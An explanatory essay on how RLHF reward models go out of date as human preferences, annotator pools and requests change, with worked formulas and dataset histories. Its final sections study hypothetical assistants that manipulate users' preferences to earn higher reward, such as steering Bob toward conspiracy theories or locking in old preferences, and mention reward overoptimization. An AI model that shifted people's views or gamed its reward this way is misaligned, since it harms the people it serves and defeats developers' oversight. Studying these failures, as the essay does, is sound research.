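# Changing human preferences and reward models trained on past preference data

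## How a reward model learns from human comparisons, and what can change afterwards

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn much of their manner from human comparisons of answers. An annotator, someone a company pays or invites to judge, reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Engineers collect many thousands of these judgments and use them to fit a reward model, which takes a request and an answer and returns a score that is higher for answers people are likely to prefer. They then train the assistant to get high scores from the reward model, because asking a person to judge every trial answer would be far too slow. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

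The judgments come from a particular group of people over a particular period of weeks. An assistant built on them may serve the public long afterwards, as tastes and expectations change, new kinds of users arrive, and newer models write the answers. A reward model can therefore become outdated. Deciding when to collect new judgments depends on how quickly this happens, which is an empirical question, and on which period's preferences an assistant ought to follow, which is partly an ethical one.

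### From the annotator's screen to the assistant

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after screening them for sensitivity to different groups' preferences and skill at spotting harmful text. A contractor saw a request, usually one that a customer had typed into OpenAI's trial interface, and ranked four to nine answers from the company's models. Each ranking gave six to 36 pairwise comparisons, depending on the number of answers. The reward model's training set contained about 33,000 requests.

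*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, shows another interface, from Anthropic's early work, where annotators placed each pair of answers on an eight-step scale from A far better to B far better, with no tie. Training kept only which answer was preferred, so a hesitant choice and an emphatic one became the same record: a request $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The preferred answer was only judged better than the other, and both may be wrong. The training calculation does not use the date, the annotator's identity or the instructions annotators had at the time.

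To turn such records into scores, engineers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward, and the left side is the chance that a person prefers the first answer. A reward gap of zero means even odds, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Fitting the reward model means adjusting $r$ until the recorded choices look as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

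$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

averaged over the dataset. Only differences between scores enter this loss. Add five to the reward of every answer to some request and every predicted choice stays the same. OpenAI fixed the zero by convention, shifting the scores until the answers that its contractors had written themselves averaged zero. So a reward model fitted to comparisons contains an ordering, with distances, but no line above which an answer is good enough.

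The assistant comes in at the next step. Seen as a rule that turns requests into answers, it is a policy, $\pi$, and training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the assistant's probabilities move away from those of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model it started from. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the assistant near the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate, and keeps the answers varied. Without it, the assistant is more likely to overoptimize, meaning that its score keeps rising while people rate its answers lower.

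The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The exponential can greatly amplify a difference in reward. Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B, which means it predicts that about 73% of people prefer A, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Ideal training would multiply the starting model's odds of giving A rather than B by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it can still turn a preference shared by 73% of people into something the assistant does almost every time. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the same formula so that the assistant trains directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model.

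### Two periods, one reward

Now let opinion change. In a first period 73% of annotators prefer A to B, in a second period only 27% do, and half of the records come from each. If a share $p$ of all the records favours A, the loss for a reward gap $d$ is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)$$

which is lowest where $\sigma(d)=p$, that is, at $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The first period alone gives a gap of 1 and the second a gap of −1. Pooled, $p$ is 50% and the gap is zero, which is exactly what the fit would return for a public that had never cared either way. Collecting more records in the same proportions does not help. It yields the same zero, with a smaller margin of error.

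The error is larger when old records outnumber new ones than when the two are evenly split. If three quarters of the records are old, $p$ is 62% and the fitted gap is 0.47 in favour of A, although 73% of people now favour B. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training would multiply the assistant's odds of giving A by about 110.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the date of a judgment as one example of hidden context, meaning anything that influences the annotator but isn't given to the reward model as input. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and evenly drawn pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) restates, for RLHF, the known problem that Borda count can pass over an option that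 beats every other one head to head.

Mixing records from different dates can easily lead a reward model to score one answer highest when most records prefer another. Suppose 60% of the records are recent and rank A over B over C, while the older 40% rank B over C over A. A wins 60% of its comparisons against each rival. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so it averages 70% and the fitted reward puts it first. The older minority's favorite comes out on top because the comparisons include C, which no record ranks first.

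All of this assumes stationarity, meaning that one reward function generated every record, whenever the annotator made it. Rafailov and colleagues describe a static dataset drawn from a single pattern of preference, and DPO uses the same data and makes the same assumption. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Right Now, Wrong Then* that a real change of opinion looks like label noise under this assumption. Their method gives the reward a time index so that recent records can count for more, which requires a date on every record. In a 2026 lecture, *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert says that preferences drift during labelling as well as after it, which is awkward for a method that collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly.

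Averaging is still reasonable, and the zero is a fair estimate, if the two periods differ only by chance or because the annotators in one of them were tired. Without dates on the records, we can't tell whether that is the case.

### Four sources of staleness

Staleness is the gap between what a reward model predicts and what the assistant's current users would judge. Some gap exists from the first day. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched the choices of their training contractors 72.4% of the time, about as often as those contractors agreed with one another (72.6%). Ageing is any increase in the gap after that, and it has four sources.

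| Source | What changes | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Preference change | The same kind of person, shown the same two answers, ranks them differently | A user who used to pick the long answer with headings now picks the three-line one |
| Standard drift | The level that an answer must reach to count as acceptable | A summary that earned a thumbs-up last spring gets a thumbs-down today, though it still beats the alternative |
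| Pool or rule change | The people who label, or their instructions | A company switches labelling firms, or tells its annotators to put accuracy above friendliness |
| Coverage shift | The requests or the answers, with preferences as they were | People start asking about a tax form that did not exist when the annotators were at work |

The difference between preference change and standard drift is easiest to see in a small model of voting from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). A voter perceives the quality of two answers, $q_A$ and $q_B$, and has a threshold $t$. The voter picks the better answer unless it falls below $t$, in which case the voter rejects both. If standards drift upward, $t$ rises, and a voter who prefers A rejects both answers more often but still ranks A above B. The same pattern appears when a voter reads more closely and finds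 more flaws in both answers, so we cannot tell from votes alone which of these happened. A preference change reverses the order of $q_A$ and $q_B$.

Comparisons carry no threshold, so drift in standards has to enter by another route, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels or a fixed cut-off score. In *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), an account of Meta's chat characters, engineers trained only on answers that reached a set reward. Standards can also shift within a single sitting. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for training agents on people's live ratings, assumes that a rater's standard holds steady for about five seconds and turns ratings into comparisons only within windows of that length.

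The pool of people whose preferences a reward model must predict can change without any time passing. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the contractors whose choices had gone into training. The drop is small, but all the contractors were working on one project under the same instructions. Those instructions also changed during the project. Contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so a contractor faced with a harmful request had reason to rank the same two answers in opposite orders at the two stages.

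Developers cause much of the coverage shift themselves. Different models phrase their answers differently, which is why Lambert advises collecting comparisons on answers from the current family of models. With each new generation of the assistant, the answers that the reward model scores become less like its training data, even if no user's preferences have changed.

### Why accuracy cannot tell the sources apart

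Developers usually check a reward model by its accuracy, which is the share of new comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer the person chose. Three of the four sources can lower this figure, and the fourth, standard drift, can lower the equivalent figure for judgements of whether an answer is acceptable. A drop from 72% to 60% may mean that public preferences have changed, or only that a new labelling firm has taken over.

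Each kind of change needs a different fix. Under coverage shift, the old labels are still true, but the reward model should also be trained on labels for the new requests. Under preference change, some old labels have become false, and keeping them does harm. Under standard drift, the ordering of responses stays the same, but the cut-off has to be reset. After a change of annotators, the new labels may be the unreliable ones.

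Statistics offers a partial way out. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, divide a loss of performance into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. Their worked case is a model that predicts employment from census data, which is right 70% of the time in West Virginia, where it was developed, and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds that are hard to predict, or similar people may have different chances of a job there. For a reward model, the input is a request with its two answers and the label is the annotator's choice. Write $R_{old}$ and $R_{new}$ for the model's expected error on a given input under old and new labels, and let $S$ be a set of inputs common to both periods. Then

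$$\mathbb{E}_{new}[R_{new}]-\mathbb{E}_{old}[R_{old}] = \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_{old}]-\mathbb{E}_{old}[R_{old}]\big)+\mathbb{E}_S[R_{new}-R_{old}]+\big(\mathbb{E}_{new}[R_{new}]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_{new}]\big)$$

The first and last terms measure coverage shift. The middle term compares old and new judgments of similar inputs, so it is defined only for the kinds of input that appear in both periods. If nobody asked a question before this year, we can't calculate how people would have judged its answers earlier. An average can also hide a large loss in a small group, and *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) extends the two-way split to search for such groups.

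The middle term still combines preference change, standard drift, and changes in the annotator pool or rules. Separating them requires evidence in which some factor is held fixed by design. Published accounts of how companies built their datasets can show when annotators or instructions changed, but they rarely include measurements of the effect. Simulations isolate preference change by construction. For instance, Son and colleagues relabelled existing datasets with one reward model for the early records and another for the late ones. This shows how a training method responds when preferences reverse, but not how often the public's preferences do so.

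Repeated surveys give more direct evidence about real people. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) gave the same participants the same choices between hypothetical kidney patients over several sessions. Because the people and questions stayed the same, pool change and coverage shift can't explain differences in the answers, but it is still difficult to tell a change of mind from a lapse of attention. Chen and colleagues instead followed public votes on pairs of AI models whose versions never changed. Voters could reject both answers, so standard drift can be seen separately from a change in ranking. Tracking the same voters over time also helps to distinguish existing voters becoming stricter from new voters joining, although the voters' requests could vary.

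Recommender systems are a further case, where the system itself may have caused the preference change it later measures. Deployed reward models provide the most realistic evidence, but it is the hardest to interpret because several things can change at once. At Meta, Nie and colleagues found that a reward model lost much of its accuracy on the next batch of comparisons, collected within a month. In that time, the users' requests, the chat model's answers and some of the questions annotators were asked had all changed.

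## Who was asked, when, and under what instructions: the record of preference datasets

To judge whether a reward model is out of date, one has to know whose preferences it was trained on, when they were collected, and what instructions the raters followed. Little of this information is public. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no developer has released an open model with its full human preference data and an account of how the data were collected. Outsiders can study some research datasets, a few of them labelled by AI models, and votes collected by public websites.

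OpenAI described its early annotators fairly well. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, surveyed 21 of the people who compared summaries for them and found a mixed group that leaned White and American. Of the 19 InstructGPT contractors who answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Both surveys were small and voluntary, but OpenAI's annotators seem to have changed a good deal within two years.

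For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic relied on US workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and on freelancers from Upwork. At one stage about 20 people supplied some 80% of the data. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) describes three newer datasets. OpenAI models labelled UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, and people labelled HelpSteer3. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analyses about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models.

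| Dataset | Who judged | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | OpenAI's own hires | Compare summaries | By 2020 |
| InstructGPT | About 40 contractors, mostly in the US or Southeast Asia | Rank answers, putting helpfulness first | By March 2022 |
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | US crowdworkers and Upwork freelancers | Pick the more helpful and honest answer or, when attacking the model, the more harmful one | By April 2022 |
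| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | Rate answers on four qualities, including honesty | Answers come from models of 2023 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | GPT-4o | Rate answers on the same kinds of quality | 2024 at the earliest |
| HelpSteer3 | Human raters | Choose between two answers | Published 2025 |
| Compar:IA | Visitors to the website | Vote for an answer or declare a tie | Since October 2024, with the time of each reaction |

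A paper's publication date gives only the latest possible date for its preference labels. OpenAI put the first InstructGPT model into trial use in early 2021, so some of the contractors' work is at least a year older than the paper. Developers can usually date their labels much more precisely. Lambert describes a typical contract with a labelling firm as six weeks of weekly deliveries, so the buyer knows roughly when each judgment came in.

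### Pools and rules that moved during collection

Bai and colleagues divided Anthropic's dataset by the kind of model that wrote the replies, so the divisions roughly follow the order in which the data was collected. The first 44,000 helpfulness comparisons used replies from a starting model. Another 52,000 came from a system that wrote several replies, usually 16, and showed the one that an early reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 came from RLHF models that the team retrained about once a week for five weeks.

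Training a reward model on the early part of the data and testing it on the late part would not isolate changes in preferences, because too much else changed. Bai and colleagues did not hold the group of workers fixed, and they expect that its quality improved. Midway through, they sent their regular workers a list of more advanced things to try. In the last phase, Upwork freelancers could also edit a reply, and the team recorded the edited version as the winner. A drop in accuracy from early to late data could come from any of these changes or from the change of model. Five weeks is also a short time for tastes to change.

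Written instructions can go out of date even when preferences stay the same. Bai and colleagues gave workers the example of a user asking what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs. They called a reply quoting $317 terrible, since the assistant could not know the price, and approved of one that admitted having no live information and suggested a search engine. An assistant connected to an airline's fares should now quote the price. People want the same thing from the answer as they did in 2022, and only the assistant's access to information has changed. This is closest to coverage shift, but the two replies could match the old ones word for word, so a filter that looks for unfamiliar text would not detect the change.

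Ouyang and colleagues told the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's data to reward humility about uncertain claims. They suspect that this instruction shaped the reward model and is partly why the finished model hedged too much on simple questions. When asked about a cannonball fired at a pumpkin, for example, the model wrote that nobody could accurately predict the result.

Compar:IA has dated votes but no way to follow individual voters over time. Zilinskas and colleagues could check their results week by week, but they could not adjust for people who voted repeatedly. A shift in the votes might therefore come from new visitors, even if no earlier visitor's preferences changed.

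### Old labels, and labels from a frozen judge

Preference datasets stay in use after newer models replace the ones whose answers they contain. UltraFeedback contains answers from Llama 2, Bard and other models of 2023, and Zamaraeva and colleagues were still running tests on it in 2026. They were studying the data itself, so their work doesn't show how many commercial assistants still learn from labels of that age. Cost is an obvious reason for old labels to persist. Lambert estimates that good human data costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and says that many new teams avoid this by using AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model. A team that trains an assistant with an off-the-shelf reward model relies on the labels that model learned from, perhaps without knowing how old they are.

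When an AI model supplies the labels, the version of the judge, the wording of its instructions, and whatever it learned about human taste before its training ended all stay fixed. UltraFeedback, for example, defined honesty as knowing what one does and doesn't know and expressing uncertainty. A developer who asks the same judge for fresh labels with the same wording gets newly dated labels that reflect the old preferences. The human judgment behind such a label can be much older than the label, since a model like GPT-4 learned partly from earlier human comparisons. Switching to a newer judge is equivalent to replacing all the annotators at once.

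AI judges and people can also disagree from the start. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimated how containing a given phrase relates to an answer's chance of being chosen, controlling for length. In HelpSteer3, which used human raters, answers containing "instead of" had 31% higher odds of being chosen. In UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture, which used AI judges, such answers had 8% and 10% lower odds, respectively. The datasets also contain different requests and answers, so the difference in judges may not explain the entire gap.

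A frozen judge has one good use in this field, as a control, because its preferences cannot change. If a reward model agrees with the judge less on new answers than on old ones, the cause must be in the requests or the answers.

### The same prose before two groups of readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) offers evidence on how much the choice of pool can matter. The researchers asked writers trained in leading US creative-writing programmes to imitate one of 50 celebrated authors in up to 450 words, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task and instructions. Two groups, 28 readers with such writing training and 516 college-educated readers recruited online, then read pairs of excerpts without knowing who or what had written them.

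Trained readers preferred the human prose for writing quality (odds ratio 0.13), while general readers preferred the AI prose (odds ratio 1.82). Each ratio is the odds of choosing an AI excerpt divided by the odds of choosing a human one, so these values correspond to AI prose winning about 27% of pairs among trained readers and about 57% among general readers.

Suppose a company fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to a mixture of these judgments. With a share $m$ from trained readers, AI prose wins a fraction

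$$p = 0.27\,m + 0.57\,(1-m)$$

of the comparisons, and the fitted reward favours AI prose whenever $p$ is above one half. That holds until trained readers supply a little under a quarter of the labels. A company that went from 10% trained readers to 40% would see its reward model reverse its verdict on the same excerpts, and anyone comparing the two versions by date could easily mistake this for a change in public taste.

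The disagreement also depended on what the AI wrote. After Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on each author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI excerpts for quality, trained readers in 58% of pairs and general readers in 70%. A reward model trained on experts' labels for the earlier AI prose would therefore mispredict their preferences about the later prose.

The trained readers may not be the correct pool, partly because they had written the human excerpts themselves, although nobody judged their own. They agreed with one another much more than the general readers did, scoring 0.41 against 0.08 for the quality of the original excerpts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the general readers' low score could reflect varied tastes as easily as carelessness. The right choice of readers also depends on whom the assistant is for.

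### Overused words

Trained readers were much more likely than general readers to mark down prose that an AI detector could recognise, and clichés explained part of this. The best-known signs of AI prose are single words, such as "delve" and "intricate". If annotators once liked these words and readers now dislike them, that would be a clear example of a reward going out of date. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) tested whether annotators liked them.

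They first compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before and one from after training that included human feedback. Both versions continued the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, against 0.6 for the earlier one, and "underscore" 125 times, against 4. It used 814 words significantly more often than the earlier version. It also used 813 of those words more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

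Human feedback was only one of several differences between the two versions, so Juzek and Ward also simulated the labelling. They had Llama write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts, discarded any that contained the most notorious words, and picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version used many of the suspect words and the other few. To choose between the versions, they recruited 400 people, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire feedback workers in the Global South. After they excluded inattentive participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the suspect words.

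Such a small preference could still matter. If a reward model learned it exactly, the reward gap would be $\log(0.524/0.476)$, or about 0.096. With the penalty weight $\beta$ at 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, ideal training would multiply the odds of the word-heavy version by $e^{4.8}$, or about 120.

The preference is less certain than the paper suggests. The main test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They reported a highly significant result, but they tested the estimate against zero, and an even split would be 0.5. The reported figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 56%. That range includes an even split.

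Participants chose the word-heavy version 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. This hints at a backlash, perhaps because participants had come to recognise the word. But Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern after the fact, and nobody had shown the same pairs to similar people a few years earlier.

Most of their own explanations don't require tastes to have changed. Feedback workers tend to be young and to live in the Global South, while most academic work on overuse comes from institutions in the Global North. Almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots, so younger annotators may have adopted them earlier than other people. Or hurried annotators may treat certain words as a sign of quality. In each case, the reward model would have predicted some readers' preferences wrongly from the start.

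### A phrase that wears out

Zamaraeva and colleagues compared the use of "rather than" in 4,744 papers on language technology from 2019 and 1,821 from 2026. The phrase had become about seven times as common, and the share of papers containing it had risen from 36% to 94%. Two of the researchers then labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, without seeing which year each came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses and 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, while the other found none of the 2019 uses and 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying.

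Of the 138 uses that annoyed at least one of the two researchers, only 19 annoyed both. But an average 2026 paper contains eight uses, and each additional use raises the chance that a reader is annoyed at least once. If each use annoys a reader with probability $q$, independently of the others, a paper with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use with probability $1-(1-q)^k$. On this assumption, 51% of the 2026 papers would annoy one researcher at least once and 42% would annoy the other, compared with at most about 1% of the 2019 papers.

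People who compare chatbot answers seem to like the phrase "rather than". Answers containing it had 24% higher odds of winning in HelpSteer3 and 37% higher in its predecessor, HelpSteer2, whereas GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback showed no preference. Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested four open reward models on sentences from the papers, comparing each original with a version that replaced the "rather than" clause with a neutral clause of equal length. Each model preferred the original for around 70% of the sentences.

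These findings are consistent even if no one changed their mind. An annotator sees the phrase once, in one of two answers, where it may look careful and precise, while a reader of research papers sees it repeatedly. The reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on a request and an answer, so it can't represent how often the reader has seen the phrase elsewhere. Updating the reward model with new one-off comparisons might well lead it to score the phrase highly again.

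Preference training may have put the phrase "rather than" into the models, but this is still a conjecture. Some evidence for it comes from UltraFeedback, whose makers gave models randomly chosen instructions. An instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% compared with an instruction to be helpful. This resembles the hedging that Ouyang and colleagues traced to their rule about humility. Zamaraeva and colleagues found evidence against the conjecture when they had an open model, Tülu 3 8B, write papers at three stages of its training. For 46 recent source papers, the model used the phrase in 11 of the papers it wrote before preference training, 12 just after, and 13 at the end. GPT-4o also seldom used the phrase, while the newer GPT-6-sol used it in every paper it wrote. Something in the later training of commercial models probably matters, but outsiders can't inspect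 it.

### What would show that taste changed

This evidence does not yet prove that preferences changed. The most serious gap is the lack of judgments from earlier readers, since both researchers read the 2019 and 2026 sentences in 2026. The 2026 sentences also more often disparage the alternative they reject, and some deny a claim that nobody had made. None of the 2019 sentences do the latter, though that sample was smaller. A reader in 2019 might have found the 2026 sentences just as irritating.

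The raters and the texts also differ. HelpSteer's raters compared answers to general requests, while the annoyed readers were two researchers who review papers in their own field and expected the newer sentences to bother them more. One of them reported becoming more sensitive as the labelling went on. Differences between the raters alone could produce a gap between the two groups as large as the one between trained and general readers of fiction.

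A convincing test would take pairs that people judged several years ago and show them to comparable people today, under the original instructions. Anthropic's comparisons from 2022 would be a reasonable choice, since Bai and colleagues published much of their guidance and described their workers. The testers would have to remove items like the flight to Atlanta, where the facts have changed, and include pairs without any suspect phrases, to see whether judgments had changed in general. They could also vary how many times a participant sees a suspect phrase before choosing. If people came to dislike it only after seeing it ten times, the cause would be repetition, and new labels for single answers would not fix the problem.

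## Theory: which moment's preferences an assistant should serve

Suppose someone runs this test and finds that comparable people now reverse many of the judgments from 2022. Retraining the reward model on the new judgments is right for many matters of taste, but it assumes that an assistant should serve whatever people want at present. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a user, Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any request she later makes for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food, the assistant has to go against one of her two instructions.

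Alice's case is harder if the assistant helped change her mind. An assistant trained for user satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up satisfied, and a new round of judgments would record this as a success. Son and colleagues' method requires a date on every record, which lets a reward model represent what people wanted in each year, but someone still has to decide which year's wishes the assistant should follow.

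### A decision process with a moving reward

Researchers usually describe a trained agent with a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and a transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state. A reward function scores the step, and it stays the same throughout. Carroll and colleagues let it move. They add a variable $\theta$ for the person's state of mind, which covers anything that affects how the person would score a step, such as tastes, beliefs or mood. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set $\Theta$ of possible states of mind, a set of actions, a reward function $R_\theta$ for each $\theta$, and the transition rule

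$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

The action $a_t$ helps determine $\theta_{t+1}$, so the assistant can change what the person will want next. In each state of mind, the person also has a score for every step, including steps that happen while they are in a different state. For example, someone sober can have firm views about what his friends should let him do when drunk.

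A policy is optimal with respect to $\theta$ if it earns the highest expected total reward under $R_\theta$ over the horizon $H$, the number of steps that count. Sometimes one policy is optimal with respect to every state of mind the person could reach, so nobody has to choose between earlier and later preferences. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous.

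In the paper's main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing him the theories puts him in an influenced state of mind at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural one. He scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's state of mind | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −100 | 10 |
| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Natural Bob wants the assistant never to show him the material, even if he became a believer, but influenced Bob always wants to see it. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the process is ambiguous.

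One option is to score each step by Bob's preferences at that step and add up the scores. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward objective, and they think recommender systems trained on clicks come close to it. If the assistant always shows the material, Bob gives −100 once and 100 at every later step, for a total of $100(H-2)$. If it always does nothing, he gives $10H$. Doing nothing scores higher over two steps, 20 to 0, but showing the material scores higher over three, 100 to 30, and the gap widens with more steps. An assistant that plans more than two steps ahead would therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he is strongly opposed at first.

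A defender of the real-time sum could reply that natural Bob's −100 must not be low enough. If the change would be so bad for him, he should score the first step low enough to outweigh all the scores that follow. Carroll and colleagues answer that influenced Bob could then raise his scores to compensate, natural Bob could lower his again, and so on indefinitely.

Reward models have a more basic problem here, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores. If 100 were subtracted from both of influenced Bob's scores, he would still make the same choices. But showing him the material throughout would then earn −100 in total at any horizon, so doing nothing would always score higher. Whether the real-time objective favours converting Bob therefore depends on the absolute level of his scores after he is influenced, which comparisons don't determine.

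Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows this more clearly. A person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in a first state of mind, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 in a second, so the person never wants to be influenced. Over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50. Influencing the person at every step but the last earns 185, because all the scores are higher in the second state of mind.

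Shortening the horizon is only a partial remedy. Carroll and colleagues prove that, when a change of mind is irreversible and its effects are certain, a long enough horizon makes influence optimal whenever the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run. Any initial drop in scores matters less as the number of steps grows. But a longer horizon helps against influence that raises scores immediately, such as clickbait, which scores well when the user clicks and loses the user's trust only later.

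The same four scores also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once she has exercised, she wants it to nudge her, even when she is tired and would object. Someone who would protect Bob might well nudge Diana, because their preferences change in different ways. The scores don't record how the preferences change, so a rule that uses only the scores has to treat the two cases alike.

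### Learning the reward once, then optimizing it

A company that fits a reward model and then trains an assistant against it for a long time is doing something close to what Carroll and colleagues call the initial reward objective. The person's state of mind when the company collected the data, $\theta_0$, supplies the score for every later step:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}R_{\theta_0}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

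The theory best fits assistants trained over long conversations. In the standard method, the reward covers only a single reply. Carroll and colleagues compare this to letting the person judge with hindsight if each word counts as a step, or to ignoring the future if each turn of the conversation counts as one.

If the reward is fixed at the start, the assistant gains nothing from making later preferences easier to satisfy, but it can still go wrong in three ways. The first is lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company learns his preferences. The assistant then keeps showing him conspiracy material, and if he recovers, it tries to convert him back. Carroll and colleagues also describe a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who likes a task more each time she does it. At first she enjoys only delivering finished soups. The robot has a reason to stop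 her from putting an onion in a pot, even when adding it would raise their score, because she might come to enjoy adding onions and lose some interest in delivering soups.

Under lock-in, an assistant has kept people's preferences from changing. When a reward model is merely out of date, people's preferences keep changing freely, and new judgments correct it. Carroll and colleagues point out that even regular retraining may not undo lock-in, because people like Bob the believer may simply repeat their old preferences when asked again.

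A model from Google DeepMind helps to show when retraining works. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, represent a user's values as a point $V$, the assistant's estimate of them as $M$, and the values best suited to current social conditions as $E$. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, their rules are

$$M_{t+1}=M_t+\lambda(V_t-M_t),\qquad V_{t+1}=V_t+\alpha(M_t-V_t)+w(E_t-V_t)$$

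Here $\lambda$ is how quickly the assistant updates, $\alpha$ is how strongly it pulls the user towards its estimate, and $w$ is how quickly the user learns from experience. If conditions move steadily by $v$ per step, the user and the assistant eventually move at the same pace, each some distance behind. Setting every change per step equal to $v$ gives

$$V-M=\frac{v}{\lambda},\qquad E-V=\frac{v}{w}\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\Big)$$

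The first gap is staleness, which a developer can measure. The second is how far the user lags behind events. When $\alpha$ and $w$ are both 0.1, an assistant that updates at a rate of 0.1 doubles the user's lag compared with having no assistant, and one that updates at a rate of 0.01 makes it 11 times as large. Frequent updating clearly helps in this case.

It helps because experience keeps updating the user's values. If $w$ is zero, $V$ and $M$ converge and then stop changing, however conditions change. A developer who then tested the reward model against its users would find perfect agreement, and retraining would change nothing. Real users presumably fall somewhere in between. The formal model also assumes that each moment has a best set of values, but a developer deciding between old and new judgments doesn't know what those values are.

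The second failure is the opposite one, in which an assistant that pursues only a person's initial preferences can cause the person to lose them. In an example Carroll and colleagues adapted from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he has done nothing about it. If his assistant motivated him to become one, he would come to dislike the life. Under the initial objective, the assistant pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, since that is what he wanted at the start.

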